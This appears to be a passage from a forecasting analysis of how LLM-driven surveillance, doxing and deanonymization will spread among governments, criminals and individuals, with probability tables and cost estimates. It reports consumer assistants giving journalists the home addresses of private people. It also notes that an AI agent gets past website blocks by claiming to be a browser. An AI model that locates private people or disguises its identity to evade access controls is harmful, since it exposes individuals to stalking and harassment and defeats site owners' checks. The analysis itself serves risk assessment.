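The probabilities in the table are judgments. Each one concerns an event that outsiders could check, so the dates depend on when evidence becomes public. Actual use will start earlier. The last column estimates how much later each event will happen because researchers have withheld prompts and code.

| Group | Event | By end of 2027 | By end of 2028 | By end of 2029 | Delay from withholding |
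|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| States and suppliers | Packaged tools are common: ten companies sell governments a product in which an LLM searches for and matches information about people | 80% | 93% | 97% | Under a month |
| States and suppliers | Abuse is routine: public evidence shows five governments using LLM-based OSINT on critics, journalists or minorities | 35% | 70% | 85% | None worth measuring |
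| Organized criminals | Packaged tools are common: researchers confirm ten services on criminal markets that use an LLM to investigate people | 60% | 80% | 90% | One to two months |
| Organized criminals | Abuse is routine: a national or international police body's yearly report calls it a common method in fraud or extortion | 20% | 50% | 75% | About a month |
| Individuals | Packaged tools are common: an untrained person can choose among ten tools that find or unmask someone for under $20 | 70% | 90% | 95% | Under a month |
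| Individuals | Abuse is routine: 50 incidents have come to light in which someone used an LLM this way against a personal target | 15% | 50% | 70% | About a month |
| Individuals | A person who can't program can get a tool that matches a whole forum's accounts | 50% | 75% | 85% | About a year |

#### States and their suppliers

A company that already sells monitoring software can add an LLM without much work, as S2T seems to have done with a single Claude account. Buyers also seem willing to pay for AI tools before seeing results. 404 Media's *This College Protester Isn’t Real* describes AI personas that Massive Blue sells to American police for talking to suspects online. Police were buying the product even though it had led to no known arrests by the summer before the article. Personas aren't OSINT tools, but the customers and budgets are similar. The 20% doubt for 2027 is mostly about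 proof, since contracts often include the term "AI" with no detail about what kind.

There is good evidence of abuse by two governments so far, China and Iran. Both cases came to light within 22 months of OpenAI's first report on the subject in February 2025, a rate of about one a year. The rate should rise, because one supplier can serve several governments. If it doubles to two a year and each discovery is independent of the others, the chance of discovering abuse by at least three more governments is 37% by the end of 2027, 79% by the end of 2028 and 95% by the end of 2029.

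The later figures in the table are lower because evidence may become scarce. Privacy International's *Artificial Intelligence Agencies* finds that intelligence agencies appear to use AI to make sense of vast amounts of public and private data, almost entirely in secret. Governments that move to open models will also no longer appear in AI companies' threat reports, which have supplied most of the evidence so far.

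Withholding hardly moves either date, because state agencies have programmers who can rebuild whatever is missing.

#### Organized criminals

Sellers of doxing services now have a strong reason to automate. In *AI Agents Enable Mass Profiling*, Paleka, Lermen and colleagues (2026) had an agent and professional investigators answer intrusive questions about the family, relationships and location of consenting volunteers. The agent matched the professionals at one-eighteenth of the cost. According to 爱范儿's *AI 已经能开盒所有人* (2026), a Chinese-language report on the study, the agent cost about $16 and the professionals nearly $300. The cheapest doxing service that Kaspersky found charged $50, so a seller with a similar agent would have at least $34 left from each job after paying for the agent.

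Most of the researchers also worked on the February deanonymization paper, so this isn't an independent reproduction. They too withheld the agent.

ARTEX, the newest attack framework, suggests that criminals can move quickly once an LLM does the skilled work. Its users need only connect an LLM of their choice, according to Cox (2026), *‘The Code Is Already Copied Everywhere’*. By November 2026 the FBI was warning of attacks on government, healthcare, defense and other sectors. The author withdrew the original, but two people hosting copies told Cox that they would keep them up. This looks much more like the spread of AdaptixC2, which took months, than that of Cobalt Strike, which took years. The comparison supports a 60% chance of ten automated doxing services by the end of 2027. The estimate isn't higher mainly because some sellers don't mention how their services work.

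Whether fraudsters will research every victim depends on the price of the research. In the phishing experiment by Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, researching the target raised the share of people who clicked by 42 percentage points. If research costs $2 a person, each extra click costs $2 / 0.42, or about $4.76. If one click in 100 leads to a theft (an invented figure), each extra theft costs $476. A tenfold fall in the price would cut that to $48. Research at the early 2026 price is profitable only against fairly rich victims, but after such a fall it would be profitable against almost anybody with a bank account. The price could fall that far during 2027.

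Police reports add a further delay. A yearly report on 2027 comes out in 2028, so the 20% chance for the end of 2027 covers only the case where a police body notices the change unusually early.

Withholding matters a little more for criminals than for states, because some sellers are small operations. But even a small seller needs only one person who can program, or who is patient enough to work with a coding agent.

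#### Individuals with a personal target

Grok, the assistant made by xAI, and Meta's Muse have both identified or located people for journalists who made ordinary requests. *Dear Chatbots* (Sherman, 2026) discusses a test in which writers at the technology site Futurism gave Grok the names of 33 people who weren't public figures. Grok returned correct, current home addresses for at least ten of them. With the three tools from the imageboard, that makes five tools an untrained person could use, though xAI and Meta may have changed their products since. The imageboard produced its three tools in about ten months. If all other sources together produce twice as many in the same time, the total will reach ten tools by the autumn of 2027.

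Sellers also have a precedent in "nudify" websites, which offer tools that turn an uploaded photograph of a real person into a fake nude image or video. ISD's *Mapping the 'Nudify' Tools Ecosystem* (2026) counted 181 of them. The first widely known nudify app, DeepNude, appeared in 2019. Most users have a photograph of one particular person and no technical skill, so they are probably the closest existing match for people who would pay to unmask an account.

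The forecast for routine abuse starts from the finished reports on at least four private people that Open Measures found on the imageboard. Going from four incidents to 50 takes about 3.6 doublings. Stalkerware gives a rough idea of how fast known incidents can grow. Kaspersky's count rose by two-thirds between 2018 and 2019, which is a doubling every 16 months, while Malwarebytes' detections in 2020 doubled about every four months. If known incidents double every eight months, a pace between those two, the fiftieth becomes known around the start of 2029. Doubling every four months would move that date to late 2027, and doubling every 16 months would move it to 2031.

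Fifty incidents is a low threshold for calling something routine, but victims will seldom notice a search, so the known cases will be a small fraction of the total.

Withholding code barely changes these dates, but it delays tools that match a whole forum by about a year. That delay could easily be six months or two years. If Lermen and colleagues had released their pipeline in February 2026, someone would probably have wrapped it in a simple interface by the end of that year, even if few people wanted it. Without that release, there is about an even chance that someone will use a coding agent to build such a tool from the paper by the end of 2027.

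### What would change the estimates

- A public copy of the matching pipeline. If somebody publishes one that works but needs a programmer to run it, the chance of a version for non-programmers by the end of 2027 rises from 50% to about 75%. Ko and colleagues' published code doesn't count, because it runs on invented records.
- The price of doxing. Sellers may never say that they use an LLM, but their prices could show it. If the cheapest services cost under $20 by the end of 2027, the chance that packaged tools are common among criminals by then should be about 85%. If they still cost $50, it should be closer to 40%.
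- Police and court cases. Prosecutors should start to find saved conversations with assistants. If fewer than ten incidents are known by the end of 2027, they are doubling more slowly than once a year, and the chance of 50 by the end of 2029 falls from 70% to about 35%. If more than 30 are known, it rises to 95%.
- Surveys. The online abuse survey by Incogni (2026), a company that removes people's data from brokers, has a category for AI-assisted stalking or monitoring. Victims can report only what they suspect, so a change from year to year will be more informative than any single figure.
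- Blocking by websites. *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web* (2026) reports that about one in five sites refuses a visitor that identifies itself as an AI agent, and that most of the refusals vanish when the agent claims to be a browser. This slows honest consumer assistants more than custom-built tools. If sites found a way to verify who is visiting, the cost of mass matching would rise and its dates would move back.
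- Refusals by consumer assistants. If Muse and its main rivals all refused to identify private people, an untrained person would have to look for a specialist service, and routine abuse by individuals would probably come a year or so later.

Accuracy could raise or lower the estimates. 爱范儿 reports that Paleka and colleagues produced dossiers on about 140 volunteers for around $100 each, and that the 89 who read theirs rated the accuracy at 8.2 out of 10 on average. Paleka and colleagues report that the median reader thought the dossier would have taken a human 30 hours. The ratings and time estimates are the volunteers' own guesses, and people who agree to such a study may be easier to investigate than most. Members of the imageboard, who were using cruder tools on people who had not volunteered, warned one another about mixed-up and invented details. If ordinary users keep getting wrong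 names, some will give up and others will harass the wrong person.

### Why the analogy could fail

In all three reference classes, people first had to obtain the tool by downloading Metasploit, stealing Cobalt Strike or paying for stalkerware. The historical intervals mostly measure how long that took. Someone with a consumer assistant already has the tool, usually for unrelated reasons. They only have to think of asking, which leaves no download, purchase or installation for researchers to count. The spread could therefore depend more on news coverage than on the technology. Millions of people might get the idea within a week from one widely shared story about a woman who unmasked an anonymous account with her phone.

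If so, the dates for individuals are too late, perhaps by two years, and abuse may already be common. The figures for states and criminals are less likely to be wrong, because those groups still need to connect models to data, write up results and organize staff, much as the users of attack frameworks did.

The same feature could also make the dates too early. Meta could change what Muse does for all its users in a single update, whereas nobody could disable every copy of Metasploit. A lawsuit or a murder might persuade several companies to restrict their tools at once, and abuse by individuals could then fall for a while even as the tools improved. This has no parallel in the history of exploits or stalkerware, and it is the main reason the forecasts for individuals need much wider margins than those for states.
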